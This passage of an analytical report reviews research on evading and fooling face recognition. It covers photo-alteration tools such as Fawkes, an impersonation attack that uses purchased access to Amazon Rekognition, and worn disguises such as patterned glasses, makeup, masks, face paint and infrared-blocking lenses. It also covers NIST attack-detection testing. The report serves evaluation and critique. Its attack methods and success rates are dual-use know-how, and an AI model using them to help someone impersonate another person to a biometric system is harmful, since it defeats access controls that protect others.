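The update to Fawkes could help only with photographs that people had not yet posted. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that this is a basic weakness of all tools that alter the gallery. Once an operator has copied a photograph, its owner can't change that copy, but the operator can process it with every new recogniser. The alteration has to work against all of them for as long as the person's face remains recognisable. Faces change slowly enough that a recogniser trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still identify them at 30.

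Suppose each new recogniser has a one in five chance of defeating the alteration, independently of the others. The probability that the alteration still works against all of the first five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Once one recogniser succeeds, the operator can keep using it on the old photographs and ignore newer ones, which may carry a better alteration. The operator must have kept the photographs themselves, because a new recogniser can't use embeddings from an old one.

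The operator has the advantage when an evader alters the gallery, because it can choose its recogniser afterwards. When an evader alters the probe instead, the operator has to choose its recogniser first, and the evader can adapt to it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues explicitly limit their argument to alterations of the gallery, so it doesn't show that evasion at the camera or by upload will stop working.

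The researchers tested two ways in which an operator could defeat the protection, using more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. They treated one celebrity at a time as the user and applied Fawkes or LowKey, at its strongest setting, to all of that person's photographs in the gallery. The system then assigned each new, unaltered photograph to the person with the most similar stored photograph. The researchers repeated this with 20 different users and averaged the error rates.

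The first method was to wait for a newer recogniser. Fawkes, which appeared in July 2020, was ineffective against MagFace, a recogniser published in March 2021. LowKey appeared in January 2021, and its developers reported that existing methods failed against commercial services, while LowKey reduced the accuracy of Rekognition and Azure to below 1%. But it was ineffective against a recogniser that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built by retraining CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI had released the same month as LowKey. They knew of no deployed system based on CLIP, so this second result shows that a newer kind of network could defeat LowKey, but not that any supplier was using one at the time.

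The second method was to train a recogniser on the tool's own output. Fawkes and LowKey are public, so an operator can use them to alter photographs of other people, then train a recogniser to give the altered and unaltered versions similar embeddings. The researchers did this with half of the celebrities, and the resulting recogniser identified users accurately despite the alterations, without losing accuracy on ordinary photographs. They could also train a detector that picked out altered photographs almost perfectly.

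In this case the operator has access to the attack, but the user can't access the operator's recogniser or find out whether the protection works. Giving each user a secret, random version of the alteration might prevent the operator from learning to resist it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues consider how to design such a tool an open problem, and an operator could still defeat it by waiting.

All of these tests used recognisers that the researchers ran themselves, not commercial services. They show that an operator can defeat the two tools, but not that a particular company has done so. The change in Azure suggests that this can happen in practice, although the update shows that new photographs could still be protected after at least one such change.

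### The Fawkes developers' answer

The chief executive of Clearview AI, a company that had collected more than 3 billion photographs from the internet, suggested that operators could train face recognition models on altered photographs. Ben Zhao, one of the developers of Fawkes, replied in the University of Chicago's *UChicago CS Researchers Create New Protection Against Facial Recognition* that this would corrupt Clearview's model, because the company would not know which photographs of a given person were altered. He added that a user's altered photographs would eventually outnumber the older ones, and that Fawkes would then work as intended.

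Zhao was responding to Clearview, but the tests by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues are relevant to both of his points. An operator that runs the public tool on its own photographs knows which ones are altered. It can train the recogniser on these before processing any photographs from the internet, which the detector can then sort. Zhao's objection is stronger against an operator that adds unsorted photographs from the internet to its training data.

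His second point depends on how large the majority of altered photographs has to be. In the Fawkes developers' own laboratory test, protection fell below 39% when slightly more than 15% of the photographs were unaltered, or nearly six altered photographs for each unaltered one. They found that flooding the gallery with pictures from a second, cooperating account could raise protection again, keeping it above 87% as long as fewer than 31% of the person's own photographs were unaltered. But this takes much more effort than running a tool on one's own photographs, and an operator could still use photographs from before the user began altering them.

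Radiya-Dixit and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument for anyone who wants lasting protection. Fawkes may still reduce recognition by an operator that uses an old recogniser and takes no precautions. People had downloaded it more than 840,000 times by early May 2022, and it was still available in early 2026, according to BGR. If an operator copied photographs that people altered with an early version, those copies still carry that version's changes.

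### When the operator names its supplier

An outsider can often find out which commercial service a business uses. Privacy rules may require the business to disclose who handles its face data, and suppliers name their customers in advertising. In 2020, Shan and colleagues could name companies and government agencies that used each of the three services they tested.

*Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* examines how knowing the supplier helps an attacker. The attacker can open an account with the supplier and compare photographs of their choice on the same service, without sending any queries to the business itself. Even if the business seems to allow only a few attempts and answers each with yes or no, the attacker can use this account to query the same recogniser thousands of times for similarity scores.

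The attack in the paper is a form of impersonation. The attacker doesn't know whose photograph the business has stored, so they try a handful of artificial faces that each resemble unusually many people to the recogniser. From the purchased service's scores, the attacker can work out the relative positions of faces in the recogniser's embedding space. That is enough to find faces that lie close to many others, even without the embeddings themselves.

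The researchers tested this attack on Rekognition for about $100. They compared it with the attacks of two others who had not bought access. One submitted photographs of random strangers, and the other designed the artificial faces using a public surrogate model. The table shows the share of people in LFW whom each attacker could impersonate within a given number of attempts, at a false accept rate of 1 in 1,000.

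| Attacker | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strangers | 0.49% | 0.98% | 2.92% |
| Faces designed on a surrogate | 0.43% | 1.25% | 3.69% |
| Faces designed with purchased access | 1.37% | 2.22% | 5.22% |

With five attempts, the surrogate gave no advantage over random strangers, while purchased access nearly tripled the success rate. Across the study's two collections of faces, an attacker with purchased access succeeded 1.4 to 3.2 times as often at this false accept rate as one who had only the surrogate. Few experiments on a commercial recogniser measure the value of access so directly. The result supports the weak form of the claim, but success rates remained low, and at stricter thresholds purchased access did not always beat the surrogate.

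The paper contains no evasion test, so these ratios don't measure how much an evader would gain. In principle an evader would have a similar advantage, because they could use the supplier's service to learn how its recogniser scores altered pictures of their own face. They would still not know the business's own settings. The researchers used only digital files and did not attack any business's system.

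Whether an attacker has access therefore depends partly on what operators publish. A business may limit each visitor to five attempts and keep its scores secret, but only its supplier can see or limit the queries that an attacker sends to the supplier. The researchers suggest that the supplier add random noise to the scores it returns, which would make the relative positions of the faces harder to work out.

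## Experiments with makeup, glasses and masks in front of cameras

Someone walking past a camera can change only their face or what they wear on it, and the lighting and camera affect how that change looks in the image the software receives. Success rates for altered image files, including those on Face++ and Rekognition, therefore don't apply to worn disguises.

### What is lost between the design and the picture

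Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, measured how much printing and scanning distorts a pattern. When they could alter every pixel of a face in a file, a white-box attack succeeded every time with an average change of 1.7 grey levels. When they printed a pattern and scanned it, the average error was 22.9 grey levels, more than 13 times as large. A faint pattern is unlikely to survive being printed and photographed, because a printer gets the same colour wrong wherever it occurs and a camera blurs fine detail. Errors that varied independently from pixel to pixel would matter less, because random changes largely cancel out in a weighted sum.

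Physical designs therefore use strong colours over large areas. People can see them, which is a disadvantage wherever a guard is watching, but the tests with realistic front ends showed that coarse patterns survive resampling better.

A worn pattern also has to work in many different pictures. Turning the head changes the pattern's shape in the image, distance changes how many pixels it covers, light changes its colours, and movement blurs it. Researchers usually allow for this by optimising one pattern over many photographs at once.

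Video gives the system repeated chances to recognise a person. In two of the studies below, the system raised an alert only after recognising someone in seven frames. The share of frames in which people evade recognition therefore doesn't measure how many of them get past the camera.

Physical tests have one advantage over most digital ones. The software processes each new picture from the start, so the results already include the effects of the front end.

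### CV Dazzle and the detectors it was designed for

The best-known physical disguise, CV Dazzle, targets the face detector, which must find a face before the recogniser has anything to compare. Adam Harvey created it in 2010 as a master's thesis at New York University. It uses bold makeup and hairstyles to hide the wearer from Viola-Jones, an open-source detector that was very widely used at the time. Viola-Jones checks each region of an image for simple arrangements of light and dark that most faces share. It does this in 20 to 25 stages and discards a region as soon as it fails one, so a disguise only has to make the face fail one stage.

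Harvey reports in *CV Dazzle* that five designs, each tried on four versions of the detector, prevented detection in 19 of the 20 combinations. The photographs were posed and lit much like passport pictures, and Harvey warns that more direct or overhead light would change the outcome.

Harvey didn't need access to any particular camera system. So many systems used the same public detector, Viola-Jones, that anyone could test a design on their own computer and expect it to work elsewhere. This was no longer true once the industry changed detectors. Harvey estimates that security systems abandoned Viola-Jones between 2013 and 2016, and since 2016 has advised against using the five designs.

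There is little evidence on how CV Dazzle performs against newer detectors. Wilber, Shmatikov and Belongie (2016, *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?*) uploaded an example to Facebook, whose detector found the face, though they note that it did not do so in every case. In an informal check of a few images, Noever and McKee (2024, *Novel AI Camera Camouflage*) report that the commercial service BetaFaceAPI detected the face in a CV Dazzle picture and in several other pictures with conspicuous makeup. Neither paper measured how often CV Dazzle fails.

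Disguises designed for newer detectors can fool them too. *Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system* (2019) describes black-and-white printed patterns, worn on a medical mask or directly on the face, that defeated a neural network detector. Harvey released two new designs aimed at neural networks in 2020, but the published table of results covers only the five old ones.

### Patterned glasses, and why plain ones matter

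Sharif and colleagues targeted the recogniser by printing coloured patterns on glasses. They built two networks on VGGFace, one to recognise 10 people and the other to recognise 143, and used full knowledge of each network to fit the patterns to it. Three of the researchers wore the glasses at a fixed distance from a camera, in a room without outside windows. The team took 30 to 50 photographs of each person per session.

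On the longer list, every photograph evaded recognition. On the shorter one, two wearers evaded it in 100% and 97% of their photographs. The third was recognized in all of his until he wore larger glasses, which covered 10% of the picture instead of 6%. With those, he evaded recognition 80% of the time. The same group's *Adversarial Generative Nets* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018) reports improved glasses for both evasion and impersonation.

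These 2016 results all come from white-box attacks. The digital glasses in *FACESEC* worked far less often when the attacker knew neither the target's design nor its training data.

The researchers also photographed the wearers without glasses, and both networks identified them correctly every time. But the researchers didn't test plain glasses, so their results don't show how much of the effect came from the pattern and how much from wearing glasses at all.

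Testing plain glasses as well as patterned ones shows how much of the effect comes from the pattern and how much from covering part of the face. Suppose a system recognises someone in 90% of pictures with a bare face and in 40% with patterned glasses. If it recognises them in 45% with plain glasses, covering part of the face accounts for 45 of the 50 percentage points lost, and the pattern for only 5. If it recognises them in 88% with plain glasses, the pattern accounts for 48. The second result would support the claim that evasion requires knowledge of the target system, while the first would count against it, because anyone can put on plain glasses without that knowledge.

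The third wearer's failure suggests that this was a real problem. Sharif and colleagues think he failed because he was the only person on the short list who wore glasses in the training photographs, so the network tended to identify anyone wearing glasses as him. If they are right, plain glasses might have been enough to make it misidentify the other two.

The paper also tests an attack with query access to Face++. The researchers trained the service to recognise the same ten people, then used its scores to design glasses for impersonation, which they drew onto photographs. All four impersonations succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries, but nobody wore these glasses in front of a camera. For evasion, the researchers first drew randomly coloured glasses onto photographs. These worked immediately on several photographs, but the researchers don't report how many they tried. Where this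 worked, the attacker needed neither queries nor a surrogate model.

### Makeup on 20 people

Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, included the missing control. They tested makeup in ordinary colours on 10 men and 10 women aged 20 to 28. They designed each person's makeup digitally, using FaceNet as the surrogate, and a makeup artist copied it onto the face. The target was an ArcFace recogniser that they had not used to design the makeup. Its gallery held two photographs of each participant, as well as everyone in LFW.

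Each participant walked down a corridor past two cameras three times, once without makeup, once with randomly chosen makeup and once with the fitted makeup. In the digital designs, the random makeup was on average slightly more intense than the fitted makeup.

| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No makeup | 42.6% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| Random makeup | 31.7% | 35.8% | 33.7% |
| Fitted makeup | 0.9% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

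The table gives the share of video frames with a detected face in which the system recognised the participant. Fitted makeup lowered this share by 46 points, but random makeup lowered it by 14, so about 30% of the loss required no information about any recogniser. The other 32 points are good evidence of a physical transfer attack, because the attacker had never queried the target.

Even without makeup, the target system failed to recognise people in more than half of the frames. Random makeup reduced recognition of one woman from 35% of frames to 4%, but recognition of another rose from 50% to 54%. If the researchers had tested only one or two people, they could easily have concluded that random makeup worked as well as fitted makeup, or that it had no effect.

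### Masks on 30 people

Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Mask*, printed the same pattern on everybody's face mask instead of designing one for each person. They fitted the pattern to an ArcFace recogniser with white-box access and tested it on the same one. Fifteen men and fifteen women walked down a corridor seven times. The gallery embeddings included versions of their photographs with ordinary masks added digitally, which made evasion harder. The threshold gave a false accept rate of 1%.

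| Worn on the face | Frames in which the system recognised the wearer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.8% |
| Mask with random colours | 54.8% |
| Plain blue mask | 53.0% |
| Mask printed with a man's lower face | 30.9% |
| Mask printed with a woman's lower face | 28.4% |
| Fitted pattern on fabric | 5.7% |
| Fitted pattern on paper | 4.6% |

The estimated effect of the pattern depends heavily on the control. The fitted fabric mask lowered recognition by 69 points. The pattern accounts for 47 of those points when the control is a plain blue mask, but only 23 when it is a mask printed with the woman's face. The plain mask shows how much covering the face contributes. The printed face also gives the recogniser misleading information about the wearer's mouth and chin. Because designing it takes no knowledge of the recogniser, it shows how much an uninformed attacker could achieve.

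The fitted mask had a clearer advantage when the researchers counted people instead of frames. A person counted as identified if the system recognised them in at least seven of ten consecutive frames. The system identified one of the 30 people with the fitted fabric mask, and at least 25 of the 30 with each control mask.

Zolfi and colleagues also ran pictures from the corridor through recognisers they had not used to fit the pattern, and report a similar effect. But all nine recognisers in the study belong to the same broad family, ResNet, so the result is weak evidence about targets with a different design. Even within the family, the pattern could be less effective on a recogniser it was not fitted to. In a digital test, a mask fitted to a recogniser called MagFace lowered the average similarity to 0.065 on MagFace, but only to 0.255 on ArcFace.

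An operator could defeat the pattern without changing the recogniser. When the researchers digitally replaced the fitted mask with a blue one before running the recogniser, recognition rose from 5.7% to 57.3%, close to the rate for people who actually wore blue masks. Someone who knew everything about the recogniser could therefore still fail against a system that included this extra step.

### A forehead patch in 2025

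Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, designed a grey patch for the forehead. They fitted it to a public ArcFace model by submitting thousands of pictures and using only the similarity scores, then tested it on ArcFace and FaceNet. They call both tests black-box, but in this report's terms only the FaceNet test is a transfer attack, because the attacker had query access to ArcFace. They did not test any commercial system.

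Ten people wore the patch while walking towards a camera and making small head movements. Indoors, ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 67% of video frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%, depending on which of two public face collections formed the rest of the gallery. The paper's table also lists slightly higher rates outdoors, but its limitations section describes the physical test as done only under controlled indoor conditions. The outdoor figures are therefore weak evidence until the researchers resolve this contradiction.

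Nobody wore a plain patch in the physical test, and the results include no run without a patch. The measure seems to be whether a stranger's photograph scored higher than the participant's own, which might happen by chance, especially in a larger gallery. Without a no-patch baseline, nobody can tell how many of the frames FaceNet would have misidentified anyway.

The researchers did use two controls in a digital version of the test. One was an unfitted rectangle, which the paper describes as grey in one place and as random noise in another. The other was a forehead copied from a different person. The table shows how often each caused a failed match on LFW.

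| Added to the forehead digitally | ArcFace | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfitted rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| Fitted patch | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

On ArcFace, which the researchers queried, almost all of the success came from the fitted pattern. On FaceNet, which they did not query, another person's forehead achieved most of the effect without any fitting, and the fitted patch added only 18 points. The paper presents the FaceNet result as strong evidence of transfer, but much of that success may only show that FaceNet fails easily when the forehead changes. SphereFace, a third public recogniser, provides better evidence of transfer because the fitted patch added 41 points there. The worn patch might show a similar division, but the physical test can't confirm it.

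### Painted faces in 2026

*Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) tested three simple patterns painted on the faces of 20 people of varied ethnic backgrounds. The researchers took 1,120 photographs of them, with and without paint, from five angles and at two distances. One pattern was random, one was a set of chevrons fitted to the recogniser TransFace, and one was a set of stripes in a restricted range of colours, fitted to another recogniser, IResNet50.

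The table shows how often ten public recognisers correctly matched photographs of the same person. TransFace, SwinFace and EdgeFace are transformers, and the rest are convolutional networks, an older type. SFace and IDiff-Face were trained on artificial faces.

| Recogniser | No paint | Random pattern | Chevrons | Stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% | 62.3% |
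| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 98.6% | 90.0% | 55.3% | 62.1% |
| SFace | 98.9% | 90.2% | 68.0% | 67.7% |
| IDiff-Face | 98.6% | 90.7% | 78.7% | 77.6% |
| IResNet50 | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% | 82.9% |
| TransFace | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% | 91.2% |
| SwinFace | 99.7% | 98.5% | 94.1% | 96.8% |
| EdgeFace | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 94.9% |
| IResNet100 | 100% | 98.4% | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| IResNet18 | 100% | 99.0% | 97.2% | 96.7% |
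| Average | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% | 82.8% |

The chevrons prevented a match about half the time on one version of FaceNet, but less than 10% of the time on each of the transformers. An evader who had tested the paint only on that version of FaceNet would greatly overestimate how well it works on the transformers. Network size doesn't explain the differences, since among the IResNets the paint worked least often on the smallest and most often on the middle-sized one.

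On average, the random pattern accounts for about a quarter of the loss caused by the chevrons. But one random pattern is a weak control, because some unfitted patterns work much better than others. In a digital test, Borsukiewicz and colleagues applied 100 random patterns to photographs of 100 people. FaceNet (trained on CASIA-WebFace) still recognised 84% of the photographs on average, but the most effective pattern reduced this to 27%. IResNet50 still recognised 98% even with the most effective random pattern. An evader using a random pattern could therefore succeed by chance against a weak recogniser, but probably not against a strong one.

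The study also shows that a simulation can greatly overstate the effect of a physical attack. Before painting anyone, the researchers used ChatGPT to add the patterns realistically to existing photographs. The ten recognisers matched only 26% of the pictures with simulated chevrons, compared with 80% of those with painted ones. For the stripes, the figures were 69% and 83%. The simulation did rank the patterns correctly.

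Besides paint and cameras, the test conditions account for some of the difference. The team photographed each participant on a single day, in consistent light, and chose the thresholds to suit these photographs. Apart from the paint, each person's pictures were therefore unusually alike, which made evasion harder. Evasion would probably be easier against a gallery photograph that is several years old. Several participants also said that the paint stopped them unlocking their phones, but the researchers did not test this systematically.

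Neither pattern worked much better than the other against the recogniser it was fitted to. The researchers fitted the chevrons to TransFace and the stripes to IResNet50. TransFace matched 90.7% of photographs with the chevrons and 91.2% with the stripes, while IResNet50 matched 80.1% with the chevrons and 82.9% with the stripes. This is only a rough test of whether fitting a pattern to the target helps, because the chevrons could use any colour and the stripes could not. But each design has only a few features to adjust, such as colour, width and angle, which leaves little room to exploit the peculiarities of one recogniser. For paint this coarse, white-box access to the target may add little to what a public surrogate already provides.

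## Tests of products in use and standardised biometric testing

The researchers who tested painted faces and printed masks ran the recognisers on their own computers. A phone or door-entry system combines a recogniser with a particular camera, a threshold that the manufacturer chose, and often a check that a real face is in front of the camera. Testers can try a disguise on the complete product without knowing these details, and the result depends on all of them.

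### A printed face on phones and access control systems

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, tried a transfer attack on eleven commercial products: three online recognition services, four online services that check whether a face is real, two phones and two access control systems. Using public recognisers as surrogates, they designed 3D-printed pieces that volunteers wore over their eyes and nose. All the attacks attempted impersonation, which the researchers consider harder than evasion.

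A printed sticker looks flat to a depth sensor, so a product with such a sensor can reject it before comparing faces. A piece with the relief of a real face is harder to reject this way, and it also transferred better in a digital test with one public surrogate. Flat patterns over the eyes and nose succeeded on a commercial service 13% or 43% of the time, depending on the method, while the best 3D version succeeded 88.5% of the time. All three succeeded every time on the surrogate itself.

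The attacker knew equally little about the commercial service in each case, so the difference in results came from the method. The 3D version adjusts only the few hundred numbers that describe a realistic face in a statistical model, instead of thousands of separate points, so it is less able to exploit the quirks of one surrogate. Stickers almost never transferred to unknown recognisers in *FACESEC*, but the 3D result suggests that better methods can partly overcome this problem.

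The researchers then tested the worn pieces on 50 pairs of people, each an attacker and the person they were trying to impersonate. Average similarity scores on the three recognition services rose from 8.5–24% to 75–84%. The results on the devices are clearer, because each device either accepts the attacker or does not. One device accepted 23 of 50 attackers, and the other three accepted 6, 7 and 3 out of 10. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

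These tests are weak evidence about evasion because the researchers stored the impersonated person's face on each device, so the results don't show whether attackers would still have matched their own photographs. The pieces also carried some of the impersonated person's features. In the digital tests, a design that started from those features succeeded on a commercial service 85% of the time, compared with 45% for one that started from random noise. Resemblance to another person may therefore explain much of the effect, as with the copied forehead on FaceNet.

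The results from the four services that check for real faces are more useful here, because a disguised traveller at an automatic passport gate may have to pass such a check as well as avoid a match. The services accepted between 41 and 48 of the 50 pieces, but they received only images and could not measure depth or infrared light themselves. The phones and access control systems had several sensors, but their counts combine the check and the match, so the counts don't show which of the two stopped the unsuccessful attackers.

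### Hiding from an unknown detector

An evader can also attack the face detector. Harvey designed CV Dazzle to work against one public detector. In *Got My “Invisibility” Patch*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to hide faces without knowing which detector a product used.

One study combined several public face detectors to map the parts of a face that detectors generally rely on, then used the map to design printed patches for the cheeks. The attack should work on an unknown detector that relies on the same parts. Seventeen people took part in the physical tests, which covered four phones, a laptop and a surveillance camera that also measures body temperature. The software included the phones' own camera apps and Alipay, a payment app.

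Ma and colleagues report that the patches disabled face detection on these products, including when participants wore hats or glasses. They also report a much higher success rate than for two earlier kinds of patch. This comparison is a partial control, because the earlier patches also cover part of the face. If the patches were of similar size, some of the effect must have come from the pattern rather than from hiding the cheeks.

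The experiment did not test recognition. A phone's camera app uses face detection mainly to focus and set the exposure, so its developers can probably tolerate more missed faces than those of a surveillance system. An evader who relies on the detector failing also needs this to happen in nearly every frame, because once the detector finds the face, the recogniser receives a mostly uncovered face, and nobody designed the patches to mislead the recogniser.

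### Why infrared-blocking glasses affect a phone and not a street camera

Several companies sell glasses that they claim interfere with face recognition by blocking infrared light. The wearer does not need to know anything about the recogniser. Whether the glasses can have any effect depends on the kind of light the camera uses.

Face ID, the face unlock system on Apple's iPhones, uses near-infrared light. According to CaraComp's *Anti Facial Recognition Glasses* (2026), the phone projects more than 30,000 dots onto the face at a wavelength of about 940 nanometres and uses them to build a three-dimensional map. Some anti-facial-recognition glasses have lenses that reflect up to 80% of near-infrared light. The light has to pass through the lens twice, on its way to the skin and back. If 20% gets through each time, only 4% returns, so the phone receives very little information about the area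 around the eyes.

An ordinary camera uses visible light, which passes through a clear lens with such a coating, so the wearer's eyes look much as they would behind normal glasses. By contrast, many sunglasses block visible light but not infrared, so a phone that uses infrared may still recognise someone whose eyes are hidden from other people (Doud, 2025).

404 Media's *Zenni’s Anti-Facial Recognition Glasses are Eyewear for Our Paranoid Age* describes a test of one such coating, ID Guard, made by the online retailer Zenni. The reporters could not unlock an iPhone with Face ID while wearing the glasses, and the lenses blacked out the wearer's eyes in pictures from infrared cameras. But 404 Media warns that an ordinary daylight photograph of the wearer would still have a good chance of producing a match in a face database. Zenni advertises the coating as a way to disrupt unwanted tracking,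 which the Face ID test does not directly measure.

PetaPixel's *These ‘Anti-Facial Recognition’ Glasses Block Surveillance Cameras* reports that Solir Optics says its sunglasses, which sell for $70 to $100, can interfere with technology that some security cameras use in casinos, concert venues and supermarkets. The original lenses were for cannabis growers who wanted to block artificial light in greenhouses. The article also describes glasses with black-and-white patterns, priced from $425 to $725, but gives no test results for either product.

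CaraComp describes a test by IPVM, a security research organisation, in which wearers of infrared-blocking sunglasses stood in front of cameras from five major surveillance suppliers. All five systems matched the wearers correctly. The glasses cost about $70 to $100 and performed no better than ordinary $25 sunglasses, so the test showed no sign of any extra effect from blocking infrared light.

This account of the test is second-hand, and CaraComp, which sells face recognition software, has a commercial interest. Its description doesn't name the five systems or give the number of wearers. The article also contradicts itself about Face ID, first stating that it still recognised the wearer and later that the lenses can block it. The result for ordinary cameras is more credible because it agrees with the physics and 404 Media's assessment, but it gives no failure rate that could apply to other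 systems.

The distinction between phones and street cameras also has exceptions. Some access control systems recognise faces in near-infrared pictures, and Cohen and Sharif (2023), in *Accessorize in the Dark*, designed physical evasion attacks for this type of recognition. Some surveillance cameras use infrared lighting in the dark, when the lenses might hide the wearer's eyes as dark sunglasses do in daylight. That might not prevent a match, since all five surveillance systems reportedly recognised people in ordinary sunglasses.

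An attacker who knows that a phone relies on infrared light can therefore stop it from unlocking without knowing anything about the recogniser. Even a design made using the recogniser's exact weights could fail if the camera doesn't record it. The camera is one of the easier parts of a product to learn about, because manufacturers often publish its specifications.

### How NIST tests software without knowing the model

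A testing body may know as little about a supplier's recogniser as an outside attacker does, but it chooses the images and knows which of them show attacks. It can run the supplier's software on its own computers and count the errors without examining the weights.

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) describes a test of this kind at NIST. It covered presentation attacks, which are attempts to mislead a biometric system by showing its camera something such as a mask or a printed photograph. In early 2023, 45 developers submitted 82 algorithms for detecting these attacks. All 82 had a function for detecting impersonation, and 27 had a separate one for detecting evasion.

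NIST ran the developers' software on about 20,000 attacks of nine types and 21,000 ordinary images. It kept the images secret and did not tell the developers which attacks to expect, so that they couldn't tune their software to the test. Afterwards it named only three of the types, which several developers' software had detected well. These were flexible silicone masks that cover the whole head, photographs held up to the camera on paper or a screen, and the protective masks that people wear against infection.

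The test uses two error rates from ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing attack detection. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the software wrongly classifies as ordinary faces. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of ordinary faces that it wrongly classifies as attacks. A stricter setting lowers the APCER and raises the BPCER, so NIST reported each rate with the other limited to 1%.

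The table gives the lowest error rate that any algorithm achieved on still images, separately for evasion and impersonation.

| Attack | Evasion: missed attacks | Evasion: false alarms | Impersonation: missed attacks | Impersonation: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicone mask | 5% | 1.4% | 0% | 0.03% |
| Photograph held up | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Photograph, close up | 6% | 5.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
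| Protective mask | 0% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| Undisclosed, type 1 | 13% | 15.1% | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed, type 2 | 12% | 3.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Undisclosed, type 4 | 62% | 19.1% | 13% | 20.0% |
| Undisclosed, type 5 | 0% | 0.05% | not tested | not tested |
| Undisclosed, type 7 | 14% | 3.5% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed, type 9 | 5.2% | 2.8% | not tested | not tested |

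Detection of evasion ranged from almost perfect to very poor. For type 4, the best algorithm missed 62% of attacks when limited to false alarms on 1% of ordinary faces. To catch 99% of these attacks, even the best algorithm for that setting would raise false alarms on 19% of ordinary faces, which would be impractical at a busy border gate.

An operator could not get all the results in a column from one algorithm, because different algorithms did best against different attacks. Some results also depend on very few images. There were only 105 images of type 2, so a 1% limit on missed attacks allowed the software to miss only one.

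Algorithms generally detected the same attacks better when used to detect impersonation than when used to detect evasion. For type 4, they missed 13% of attacks when used for impersonation and 62% when used for evasion, on sets of 619 images each. Part of the difference between the columns may come from choosing the best of 82 algorithms for one and the best of 27 for the other. But Ngan and colleagues also found that error rates differed within single algorithms that had a function for each task, which they take as evidence that developers had aimed the two functions at different kinds of attack.

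NIST also used every impersonation attack in the evasion test, assuming that someone who looks like another person no longer looks like themselves. This is reasonable for a silicone mask that covers the whole head, but less safe for a partial disguise, because an altered face can match two people at once.

Many of the test conditions were easier for the software than those on a street. The subjects cooperated, kept a neutral expression and stood near the centre of the picture, in front of a fixed colour camera. But the software also had less to work with than a complete product might have, because NIST excluded infrared and depth sensors and systems that ask the person to blink or turn their head. NIST also excluded digital attacks, in which someone feeds an altered image directly into the system, so the test has no counterpart to the Face++ and Rekognition results, which used uploaded files.

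NIST's results are also limited because it used archived images, so nobody had fitted the attacks to the submitted software. A low error rate shows that an algorithm detects those attacks, but an attacker who could study the algorithm might find one that it misses. The theory suggests that fitting attacks to the algorithm could make a large difference for subtle changes and a smaller one for a silicone mask.

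### An undetected attack and a failed match

None of NIST's figures is an evasion success rate as this report defines it. The algorithms checked whether a picture showed an attack and did not compare the person with a gallery. An attack that they missed may still leave the person recognisable. Software can also detect every protective mask while a recogniser still matches many of the wearers, as happened with the plain blue masks in the corridor test by Zolfi and colleagues.

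Suppose 100 people in disguise walk up to a passport gate. The detection software stops 40 of them and misses 60, so the APCER is 60%. The recogniser correctly matches 24 of those 60 to their own records. The other 36 avoid both checks, so 36% get through. If the recogniser had matched all 60, nobody would have got through, but the APCER would still be 60%.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 has a separate measure for complete systems, the concealer attack presentation non-match rate. A concealer is a person who hides their identity, and the 2017 edition defines the rate as the share of attempts in which the system does not match a concealer to their own stored reference. Testers have to calculate it separately for each kind of disguise. For systems that search a gallery, a corresponding rate gives the share of attempts in which the search does not identify the concealer.

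These rates come closest to the success rates in the research papers and, like them, need a baseline from people without disguises. The consequences of detection also differ between settings. At a passport gate, an alarm brings an officer over, but a search of old photographs may involve no detection software, in which case only the failure to match matters.

### From stored images to live systems

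ISO/IEC 19795, the international standard for testing biometric performance, distinguishes three kinds of evaluation. In a technology evaluation, testers run algorithms on stored images. In a scenario evaluation, volunteers use a complete system in a setting that imitates a real application. In an operational evaluation, testers measure a system where it is deployed, with the people who normally use it or walk past it.

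NIST's test is a technology evaluation. Every algorithm received the same images, so differences in the results came from the software, and NIST could repeat the test. But no camera took new pictures and no real users interacted with the system. Most of the laboratory experiments on altered photographs are technology evaluations in the same sense, although the researchers didn't necessarily follow the standard.

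The tests on phones, access control systems and surveillance cameras are closer to scenario evaluations. They include the camera and the supplier's settings, but they use few people, and the results apply to the conditions the testers set up. Those conditions can affect accuracy even without an attack. In 2023, IPVM compared surveillance cameras and software from eight suppliers, varying the camera angle, the lighting and what people wore. Biometric Update's *IPVM launches evaluation of facial recognition systems in real world conditions* reports large differences between the products and accuracy that often fell short of the advertised 99% or more.

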